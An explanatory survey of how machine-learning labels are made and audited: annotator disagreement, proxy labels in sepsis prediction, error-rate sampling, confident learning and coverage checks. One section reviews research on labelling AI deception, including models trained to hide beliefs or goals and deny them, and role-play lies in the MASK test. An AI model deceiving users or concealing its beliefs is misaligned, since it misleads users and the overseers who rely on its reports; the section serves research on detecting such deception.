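Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each item has one true label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether that holds for natural language inference. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. For example, if a woman is on a beach, she is certainly outside, but her hair may or may not be brown.

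The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, and others who had too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, each pair's ratings should form a single bell curve, perhaps a wide one for a hard pair. The researchers fitted both a single curve and a mixture that could use several curves to some of the ratings, then tested both on ten ratings they had held back.

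For most pairs, a single answer plus noise described the ratings as well as the mixture did. Where the two differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the held-back ratings better, so the separate groups of answers were not accidents of a particular sample of raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that disagreement persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied the amount of context. When a pair splits people between "definitely true" and "definitely not true", the average rating lies in the middle, where almost nobody put the slider.

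This is good evidence that some disagreement isn't due to carelessness. It doesn't show that people would still disagree under a stricter rule, because the researchers deliberately gave only light instructions and told people to use their best judgement.

### Enforcing one view or recording many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much a stricter rule can increase agreement between annotators in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one view set out in guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The chance agreement in the table is calculated from the other two numbers.

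| Instructions | Average agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | about 67% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | about 71% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | about 68% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other as little as those who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Annotators given a one-sentence definition may therefore still apply their own. The detailed guidelines made annotators consistent, but the experiment didn't test whether those guidelines captured the right idea of hate speech.

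Prescriptive labelling suits a company that has to apply one content policy. Every disagreement is a reason to correct the annotator or the guidelines, and outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. But the people who write the guidelines can overlook minority views, and no guidelines cover every post.

Descriptive labelling suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary. Röttger and colleagues cite one survey in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. A prescriptive dataset would have treated that difference as error. But descriptive labelling needs many more annotators. One study they cite recruited 641 people to represent a range of opinion, but could collect their labels for only 15 examples. Because there is no agreed right answer, it is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless label, and kappa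 no longer indicates the quality of the data.

Builders often mix the descriptive and prescriptive approaches by asking labellers for their personal opinions and then keeping only the majority label. The resulting classifier enforces a single view that nobody has written down and that depends on who did the labelling. If a classifier must give one answer that affects people, the prescriptive approach is usually better, because those people can at least dispute the written rule. Builders can still collect descriptive labels first to learn which cases the rule has to settle.

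The same choice arises with the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) found both approaches in use. Google's guidelines for its LaMDA model defined safety in detail, while Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. One early OpenAI paper called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discussed disagreement as noise that averaging might reduce.

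### When the label is calculated from the inputs

Some builders avoid human judgement by taking labels from existing records. Geiger and colleagues describe a hiring system that Amazon abandoned after finding substantial gender bias. Its labels recorded whom managers had hired, so it learned to imitate their decisions. Another group claimed to recognise criminals from their faces, but its photographs of criminals were prison mugshots and the rest came from professional profiles. Critics pointed out that people usually smile only in the profile photographs.

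A proxy label causes a different problem when the builder calculates it from measurements that the model also receives. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler studied this in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023), using data from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. A standard definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected or confirmed infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. Of the 22 sepsis-prediction studies in one review, 21 labelled patients by rules of this kind.

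The liver part of the SOFA scale shows the problem most simply, because it depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood:

| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Liver score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| Above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Above 11.9 | 4 |

A neural network with bilirubin among its 43 inputs predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy on test data, but it had learned almost nothing about liver failure beyond the scoring table. When the researchers replaced the bilirubin values with the average, it predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of patients' measurements whose true score was 0.

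Suspected infection alone explained 98% of the variation in the sepsis label. Without it, the other measurements the researchers tried explained 6%. The organ-failure condition had little effect, because only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2. An infection counted as suspected when doctors had given antibiotics and taken blood for culture. A model that does well on these labels may therefore mostly detect that doctors already suspect an infection, which is of little use as an early warning.

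When a formula computes the labels from some of the inputs, every label can be correct under the definition, and an ordinary test set won't expose the circularity because its labels come from the same formula. Hagmann and colleagues propose a two-step check. The auditor looks for the simplest model that reproduces the labels almost perfectly from a few inputs, then adds the other inputs and sees whether their contribution drops to zero. If it does, the few inputs define the label, because inputs that were only strong predictors would leave the others some influence.

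A builder who finds such an input can get labels from a separate source, such as doctors' diagnoses, or keep the input and change the task. For example, a model could forecast the next day's bilirubin level, and a program could then apply the table to the forecast. Applying the definition to existing measurements doesn't require machine learning.

### When the label depends on what an AI system believes

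Researchers are trying to build detectors that warn when an AI system deceives its users or developers. They need answers labelled "deceptive" or "honest", and those labels depend on what the system believed and was trying to achieve.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. A stick insect misleads birds without a strategy, and so might a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. To show that a system is deceiving strategically, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the system's behaviour changes with what the other party seems to believe.

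Most examples also come from invented scenarios. In one from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included the lie, surrounded by stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, although an actor saying the same line would not be deceiving anyone. When the researchers asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger, newer ones mostly rated them implausible.

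A model's answer is often labeled a lie because the model answered differently in another context, but a prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed the model's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest.

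#### Labelling falsehoods instead

One response is to choose a category that is easier to establish. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, label "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes to be false, and leave intent out. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search the model has just run.
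- The model says it when the researchers remove whatever was putting pressure on it to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in its training without learning it.

Their dataset of 163,016 conversations relies on the first ground, sometimes supplemented by well-known facts. Most labels can therefore be checked from the text alone, and the same labels can be used for many different models. But the category no longer includes true statements that mislead. Smith and colleagues had already considered this approach and found that some of the old difficulties return. For example, it is unclear whether lines in a role-play count as falsehoods, and part of the new dataset is built from MASK.

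Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, by comparing them with the judgements of another AI model, Claude Fable 5, which had received a similar definition. If that model applies the definition well, the estimate is evidence that the labels follow it, but it can't show how well knowingly false statements represent deception.

#### Training a model to lie

Another approach is to train a model to hide something, so that the researchers know what it is lying about. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the sentence automatically. Researchers can't rely on the models' own reports to settle this, because Llama 3.3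 70B, the basis of many of these models, wrongly confessed to hidden goals or similar behaviour on four of 22 questions before any such training.

The researchers looked for beliefs that showed up in other tasks. They trained models to assume that the user is a woman or a man but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, one model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". On such indirect questions, the better pair of models showed the trained assumption 78% of the time. An earlier model, which another group had trained to treat users as women, still assumed they were men 23% of the time.

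Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so this method can only produce lies that an existing method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues kept only answers whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Of the four detectors they tested, the one that read this reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.50 to 0.65 for the others. As with sepsis, this detector's input included the evidence used to label the answers, and they acknowledge that their selection favoured it.

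Simpler label errors can add to these problems. A test called Harm Pressure labels a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science wrongly after the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and this checker disagreed with the key on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker can also make mistakes, but where the key is wrong, an answer labelled as a lie may be correct.

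Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their detectors work well on models with hidden goals, on which Cooney and colleagues' detectors had mostly failed. This suggests that detectors trained on labels based on plain contradictions can learn something more general. But the test labels rest on the assumption that training gave each model the goal as a belief, which Cooney and colleagues question. Smith and colleagues expect better examples from systems that act as well as talk, because an action can contradict what a system says it believes. Dataset builders can already record the evidence for each label, so that users who reject one kind of evidence can remove the examples that depend on it.

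## Estimating how many labels are wrong and finding them

An auditor can estimate how many of a dataset's labels are wrong by checking a random sample, but this finds only the errors in the sample. If 8% of 100,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 80 of the 8,000 errors. To find the rest, the auditor has to rank all the examples by how suspicious they look and review the top of the list. Suspicious examples are wrong more often than others, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the whole dataset's.

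### Estimating the error rate

A simple random sample gives every example the same chance of selection. To estimate an error rate of about 8% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.02² ≈ 707 reviews.

Stratified sampling can reduce this number. The auditor divides the dataset into groups, called strata, takes a random sample from each, and combines the results:

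estimated error rate = W_1 p_1 + W_2 p_2 + ...,

where W is a group's share of the dataset and p is the error rate in its sample. Suppose 20% of the pictures in a collection have the label "cow", and 38% of those labels are wrong. Of the "not cow" labels, only 0.5% are wrong. The overall error rate is again 8%.

| Design | Share of reviews spent on "cow" labels | Reviews needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
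| Simple random sample | About 20% | 707 |
| Strata sampled in proportion to their size | 20% | 491 |
| More reviews in the less predictable stratum | 63% | 227 |

The last design, called Neyman allocation, gives each group a share of the reviews proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), so large groups and groups with many errors get more. About 24% of the reviewed labels would then be wrong, a higher share than in the full dataset, so the weights W matter a great deal when estimating the overall error rate. If both groups had the same error rate, stratifying would not reduce the number of reviews needed. The auditor doesn't know the error rates beforehand, and the formula becomes unreliable in a group where the sample is likely to contain no errors.

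#### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An auditor who doesn't know the error rate can't calculate the required sample size in advance. Ordinary confidence intervals are only valid for a sample size fixed beforehand, so they aren't valid if the auditor keeps reviewing labels until the margin of error is small enough. Each time the auditor recomputes the interval, there is another chance that it misses the true error rate.

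*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers simulated 100 audits of randomly sampled wildlife records from Kenya. After every 25 reviews, they used a statistical model to calculate a 95.5% interval for a score of species diversity. The final interval contained the true score in 96 audits, but all the intervals contained it in only 53.

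A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval I_t after each review t, with the guarantee that

P(the true value is in I_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

The auditor can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against each possible error rate. For a candidate rate of 20%, the gambler starts with 1 dollar, which is multiplied by 1.15 for every correct label and by 0.4 for every wrong one. If the true rate is 20%, the game is fair, since 0.8 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1, so the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 44 is at most 1 in 44.

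Suppose the auditor finds 6 wrong labels in the first 75 reviews. The gambler now has

1.15^69 × 0.4^6 ≈ 63 dollars,

so the auditor permanently rules out 20%. A second gambler bets that the rate is higher than the candidate. The candidates that survive both gamblers form the interval, and the chance of ever ruling out the true rate is at most 2 in 44, or about 4.5%.

ATLAS, published by Lin and colleagues in October 2026, combines a confidence sequence with stratified sampling that adapts during the audit. Before each review, it predicts the error rate in every stratum from the reviews so far. It then chooses the next record at random, favouring large strata with unpredictable labels, but with 30% of the probability spread evenly over all the remaining records. It gives results from favoured strata less weight, in proportion to how much it favoured them. Bad predictions therefore increase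 the number of reviews needed but do not bias the estimate.

Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on four datasets whose labels people had already corrected, so each review meant looking up the corrected label. The datasets were the Kenyan records, CIFAR-10N (small photographs labeled by crowd workers), ImageNet's validation set with the ReImageNet labels, and CleanCoNLL (news text with names marked). The table shows the median number of reviews needed for a margin of two percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

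| Method | Valid at any stopping time | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Yes | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| The same confidence sequence with simple random sampling | Yes | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| An earlier confidence sequence from 2020 | Yes | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| Ordinary formula, using the true error rate | No | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

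On ImageNet, being able to stop at any time nearly doubled the number of reviews compared with the ordinary formula. Adaptive sampling saved only 9%, probably because the strata were 964 categories with about 32 pictures each. ATLAS stopped after reviewing one or two pictures per category, too few to learn which categories were bad. The Kenyan records had only 46 strata, and ATLAS needed less than half as many reviews there as the ordinary formula.

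In the ImageNet test, 8.09% of the 30,908 records had wrong labels, compared with 12% in ReImageNet. The rate was lower because Lin and colleagues kept only pictures with exactly one valid original label and one valid corrected label. Most of the gap comes from leaving out pictures that show no ImageNet category. Among all of ReImageNet's single-category pictures, 8.8% of the labels are wrong, and the removal of unresolved cases probably accounts for the rest of the difference.

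#### Categories that are almost entirely wrong

A dataset's overall error rate can hide categories with far more errors. For *Bugs in the Data*, 20 wildlife experts checked all 13,450 validation pictures in ImageNet's 269 wild-animal categories. They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 categories, at least half of the labels were wrong.

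| Category | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% |
| Rock crab | 96% |
| Tailed frog | 96% |
| Kit fox | 92% |
| Goldfinch | 90% |

The black-footed ferret is a rare, nocturnal animal, and only 2 of the 50 pictures labeled as one are correct. Other errors came from lack of knowledge. In the "centipede" category, 60% of the pictures are mislabeled, and most of those show millipedes or furry caterpillars. Both the people who captioned the photographs online and the crowd workers who checked them could make this mistake.

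An auditor could look for categories like these by checking three random pictures from each of the 269 categories, 807 in total, and investigating every category with at least two wrong labels. This would catch a category where 90% of the labels are wrong 97% of the time, and would raise a false alarm for a category with 5% errors less than 1% of the time. The reviewers would need to recognise the animals in the pictures, such as a black-footed ferret.

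### Finding the wrong labels

The simplest way to look for wrong labels is to check where a good model disagrees with them. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, five reviewers examined the 676 apparent mistakes that a 2022 model made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. They found that in 298 cases (44%), the prediction was right or at least defensible, or the label was wrong. The paper's title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labeled "dough" and that the model classified as "bagel". With a weaker model, most disagreements would be the model's mistakes, so a useful method has to account for the model's weaknesses.

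#### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The method has five steps and needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities.

1. **Get out-of-sample probabilities.** Divide the dataset into, say, four parts. Train a model on three parts and have it predict the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A model that had trained on a wrong label might simply have memorised it.
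2. **Set a threshold for each category.** The threshold t_j is the average probability of category j among the examples labelled j.
3. **Fill in a count matrix.** An example labelled i counts towards cell (i, j) if its probability for j is at least t_j. If several categories pass, the most probable one counts. If none does, the example is left out.
4. **Estimate the number of errors.** Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. The cells off the diagonal then estimate how many labels are wrong, and in which direction.
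5. **Rank the suspects.** Sort the examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, with the lowest first.

The following toy example has ten pictures, four labelled "cow" and six labelled "not cow". Because cows are in the minority, the model tends to give "cow" low probabilities.

| Picture | Given label | Probability of "cow" | Counted as | Ranking score |
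|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cow | 0.70 | Cow | 0.40 |
| B | Cow | 0.62 | Cow | 0.24 |
| C | Cow | 0.56 | Cow | 0.12 |
| D | Cow | 0.04 | **Not cow** | −0.92 |
| E | Not cow | 0.02 | Not cow | 0.96 |
| F | Not cow | 0.04 | Not cow | 0.92 |
| G | Not cow | 0.06 | Not cow | 0.88 |
| H | Not cow | 0.10 | Not cow | 0.80 |
| I | Not cow | 0.30 | Left out | 0.40 |
| J | Not cow | 0.49 | **Cow** | 0.02 |

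The thresholds are

t_cow = (0.70 + 0.62 + 0.56 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.48

t_not cow = (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.94 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.51) / 6 ≈ 0.83.

Picture D has a probability of 0.96 for "not cow", well above the threshold of 0.83, so it counts as a probable error. Picture J shows why each category needs its own threshold. The model considers "not cow" slightly more likely, which matches the label, so a check for plain disagreement would not flag it. But its probability of 0.49 for "cow" is above the model's average of 0.48 for pictures labelled "cow", so it also counts as a probable error. Picture I reaches neither threshold, so it is left out of the count.

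| | Probably cow | Probably not cow |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cow" | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled "not cow" | 1 | 4 |

The second row adds up to 5, but there are six such labels, so step 4 multiplies the row by 6/5. The estimated number of errors is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, or 22% of the labels. The ranked list starts with D and J, which a person should check.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. The main condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. Jaguars may be labeled "leopard" more often than "bathtub", but every jaguar must have the same chance of getting each wrong label. The members of a category must also be more likely to get its label than the members of any other category are. Finally, any errors in the model's predicted probabilities must be too small to put them on the wrong side of a threshold.

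Real datasets rarely meet these conditions. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers applied the method to ten well-known test sets and had five crowd workers check each suspect label. On average, 51% of the checked labels were wrong, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, the workers confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 suspected errors, so about 6% of all the pictures were mislabeled.

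These are minimum figures, because nobody had checked the pictures that the method did not flag. The researchers then had experts review a sample of both kinds. The experts found fault with the labels of 41.4% of the flagged pictures and 16.0% of the others. Since the flagged pictures were only 11% of the total, the combined rate is

0.11 × 41.4% + 0.89 × 16.0% ≈ 19%,

about three times the original estimate. This count is strict, because it includes pictures where the given label and an alternative were both correct. Leaving those out brings the rate down to about 9%. Under either definition, confident learning had flagged only a quarter to a third of the faulty labels. Anyone who uses such a method to estimate an error rate therefore also has to review a random sample of what it passed.

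#### Watching the model learn

Out-of-sample predictions require training a model several times. Training one model on all the data and recording its predictions after each epoch, or pass through the data, takes less compute. Early on, a network mostly learns patterns that many examples share. A horse labelled "cow" looks like the correctly labelled horses, so the model first predicts "horse" and memorises the wrong label only later.

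The area-under-the-margin method uses this delay. After each epoch, it subtracts the model's score for the given label from its highest score for any other label, then averages the differences across epochs. For the mislabelled horse, the differences over four epochs might be 3, 2, 0 and −3. The last number would suit a correct label, but the average is 0.5. A genuine cow might have −1, −3, −4 and −5, with an average of −3.25. Dataset cartography averages the probability that the model gave to the label in each epoch, and also records how much that probability varied.

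*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) split methods for detecting wrong labels into components and recombined them. No combination was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the model's predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then calculated the margin from that average. Most methods other than confident learning did not need out-of-sample predictions and often did better without them.

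All these methods work less well as the model starts to fit the wrong labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) therefore uses loss functions that make the model less likely to fit them, and reports that this improves detection with both confident learning and area under the margin.

#### Tracing influence

Influence methods estimate how much a training example affects the model's predictions. They use the example's gradient, a list of numbers describing how each of the model's coefficients should change to fit that example better. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also helps the model fit the other. An auditor who finds a cow classified as a horse can therefore look for the training pictures that contributed most to the mistake.

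An example's influence on itself can also reveal a wrong label, because the model can fit a horse labelled "cow" only by making a special adjustment for it, whereas hundreds of other cow images help it fit a correctly labelled cow. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up this self-influence over several copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

#### Auditing a model that has already memorised its labels

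Sometimes an auditor gets only a finished model and its training data. By then, the model may confidently predict nearly all of the wrong labels it was trained on, so they look like correct ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for this case called the label-swap audit.

The size of an example's gradient depends on a factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to its label. As the model memorises the label, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing. The audit removes this factor by dividing the absolute values of the gradient by their sum:

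q(y) = |g(y)| / (sum of the absolute values of g(y)),

where g(y) is the gradient of an example with label y. The gradients (0.3, −0.9, 0.3) and (0.003, −0.009, 0.003) both give (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The result, called the gradient allocation, shows where in the network the example calls for change, but not how much.

The audit calculates the average allocation for each label. For a picture of a cat labelled "dog", it finds the other category whose average is most similar, gives the picture that label instead, and recalculates its allocation. If the picture fits the new category better than the old one, the audit flags it and proposes the new label. The audit needs no threshold and no examples known to be correct.

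Li and colleagues tested the label-swap audit on image models trained for 40 epochs, which had memorised 99–100% of their wrong labels. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong label scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, 40% of which were wrong, this happened 95–97% of the time with the audit but only 74–76% of the time with the model's loss, its error on each example. The next table compares the audit with confident learning, averaged over 11 sets of noisy labels with 5,000 examples from each.

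| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | Four further trainings | The finished model and its data |
| Time | About 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Wrong label more suspicious than a right one | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Flagged labels that were really wrong | 85% | 94% |
| Number flagged, compared with the true number of errors | 93% | 74% |

The audit is fast and its flags are mostly right, but it misses many errors, particularly those between similar categories. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 categories, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated categories and 28% of those within a group of related ones. In a test with 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species and 49% of those they had changed to a related one. The share of labels it flags is therefore best read as a minimum error rate. The audit also worked less well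 on text, where it rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one only 72% of the time.

A builder who controls the training can use a simpler method, which is to save an early copy of the model and look at its loss on each label. This takes almost no extra resources. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the plain loss of a copy saved after two epochs separated wrong labels from right ones slightly better (98%) than the label-swap audit did on the finished model.

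### Why these methods miss systematic errors

All of these methods judge a label by a model that learned from the same labels. If a mistake is common enough, the model learns it as part of the category. Suppose annotators label a share r of all calves "not cow", and a good model learns this pattern. For a new calf, it will give "cow" a probability of 1 − r and "not cow" a probability of r. The ranking score from confident learning for a calf wrongly labelled "not cow" is then

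r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1,

and for a calf correctly labelled "cow" it is 1 − 2r.

| Calves labelled "not cow" | Score of the wrong labels | Score of the right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The wrong labels go to the top of the list when 10% of the calves are mislabelled, but the correct ones do when 90% are. In the 90% case, an auditor who automatically replaced every flagged label would remove the last correct calf labels from the dataset. Out-of-sample prediction does not help, because the same mistake occurs in every part of the data.

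Methods that track training fail for the same reason. The model learns "calves are not cows" early, like any common pattern, and has to memorise the exceptions later. A wrong label has low self-influence when hundreds of other calves share it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) makes this argument about confident learning, area under the margin and ranking by loss. The errors in that collection of scanned documents come from unspecified category boundaries, so they follow the same pattern in the training, validation and test data. The audit therefore relied on human review to establish the error rate.

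Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain categories to one fixed, similar category, leaving 60% of the labels in each category correct. The label-swap audit separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning in every run of this test. They also changed 60% of all labels at random, which left the correct label far more common than any single wrong one. None of their artificial errors made one wrong label outnumber the right one. The audit calculates its averages from the given labels, so there is little reason to expect it to work when a wrong label is more common than the right one.

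Only two of the pictures labeled "black-footed ferret" in ImageNet's validation set are correct. If the training pictures are mislabeled in the same way, a model trained on them will learn to label other animals as black-footed ferrets, and the two correct pictures will look like the errors. An expert who looked at a few pictures from every category would notice the problem.

### How much label errors matter

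Some early research concluded that wrong labels were not a major concern because neural networks are naturally robust to them, which is partly true for random errors in training data. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, 58% of the labels in a ten-category dataset were wrong. Within each category, the correct label appeared on 42% of the pictures and each wrong label on about 6%, so the correct label was still the most common. After two epochs, the model's loss was higher for a wrong label than for a right one 99% of the time. The model had learned the categories despite the errors, although earlier training on ImageNet probably helped.

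This tolerance disappeared with longer training, and after 40 epochs the models had memorised the errors. Removing the examples flagged by the label-swap audit and retraining raised test accuracy by 28 to 47 points in the tests with 60% random label changes, and by 11.5 points on average over all 22 sets of noisy labels. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. Even careful labelling by experts can leave errors worth fixing. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong labels in medical images by comparing a model's internal features for each image with those typical of the image's category. In one example, further training on the corrected labels reduced the number of test errors by 33.8%, which would turn an error rate of 10% into 6.6%.

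Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones because a network can't average them away. If the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, a model that has learned the mistake will score higher than one that has learned the intended concept.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* tested whether correcting wrong labels changes the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. The corrections hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set, but they almost reversed it on the images whose labels were wrong and had a clear correction. On those images, NASNet fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last place to first.

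The ranking on a whole test set can therefore depend on how many pictures with corrected labels it contains. Suppose a large model is right on 90% of the ordinary pictures and 50% of the corrected ones, and a small model on 87% and 65%. The small model is better overall once corrected pictures make up more than a sixth of the test set. The researchers simulated noisier versions of the real test set by randomly removing pictures whose original labels were correct. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when corrected pictures reached 9% of the test set, up from 2.9% originally.

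The reversal may be exaggerated. Confident learning used ResNet-50 to find these ImageNet pictures, and a correction counted only if people agreed with the label that ResNet-50's predictions suggested. This favours models that tend to agree with ResNet-50, which rose to second place. The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues did not select pictures this way, and it shows a much weaker effect. On single-category pictures with wrong original labels, the four models trained on ImageNet's labels all scored between 35.6% and 36.7%, and the best model overall came last.

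However, the new labels changed the ranks of five of the ten models on the test set as a whole. The table shows these five.

| Model | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with new labels | Change in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3rd to 5th |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4th to 3rd |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5th to 7th |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6th to 4th |
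| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7th to 6th |

The three SigLIP models, which learned from pictures paired with text, moved up. EfficientNetV2 and DINOv3, whose classifiers learned from ImageNet's own labels, moved down. Some of these differences are only a few tenths of a point, but someone choosing between EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2 would have chosen differently depending on which set of labels they used. If the budget covers correcting only part of a dataset, it is usually better to start with the test set. It is smaller, and without correct test labels nobody can tell whether cleaning the training data has helped.

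How much an error matters also depends on what people use the labels for. The Kenyan records that Lin and colleagues studied come from a scheme that pays landowners for biodiversity. One component of the payment is the effective number of species,

exp(−Σ p_s log p_s),

where p_s is the share of records that show species s. Two equally common species give 2, and a 99-to-1 split gives 1.06. The submitted labels gave 8.16, but the experts' corrections brought it down to 4.94, so the errors had inflated the score by 65%. Confusing two common, closely related species may hardly change such a score, whereas labelling cattle as lions can add a rare species that was never there.

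## Finding the kinds of example that are missing

The simplest way to look for missing kinds of example is to list the ways members of the category vary and compare the dataset with that list.

### Counting combinations of attributes

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, turn such a list into a systematic check. The auditor names some attributes, such as ground and light, and the values each can take. A pattern P fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, as in "at night" or "in a barn at night". Its coverage, cov(P), is the number of examples that match it. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below a threshold τ.

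A single gap can produce many uncovered patterns. A dataset with too few cows on sand also has too few cows on sand by day, too few on sand at night, and so on. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look for maximal uncovered patterns, which describe each gap as generally as possible. An uncovered pattern P is maximal if

cov(P) < τ, and cov(P′) ≥ τ for every P′ that leaves open one more of P's attributes.

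Suppose a builder has 1,000 cow pictures and sorts them by ground, by light, and by whether the whole animal is visible.

| Ground | Day, whole | Day, partly hidden | Night, whole | Night, partly hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 520 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 820 |
| Barn | 90 | 50 | 9 | 13 | 162 |
| Sand | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 622 | 256 | 89 | 33 | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 30, 13 patterns are uncovered, but only three are maximal: "sand" (18 pictures), "barn at night" (22), and "partly hidden, on pasture, at night" (20). The last is maximal because each pair of conditions in it has enough pictures: 100 on pasture at night, 220 of partly hidden cows on pasture, and 33 of partly hidden cows at night.

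The same table shows how many pictures to add. If the builder wants at least 30 for every pair of values, filling each gap separately would take 92 new pictures. But a picture of a partly hidden cow on sand at night counts towards two of those gaps, so 42 pictures on sand and 8 in barns at night are enough. Finding the smallest set of additions is computationally hard when there are many attributes, so Asudeh and colleagues use an approximation that repeatedly picks the combination that fills the most remaining gaps.

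They applied the method to COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 American criminal defendants, using sex, age, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10 records, each value had enough records on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs of values. For example, the data contained only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times.

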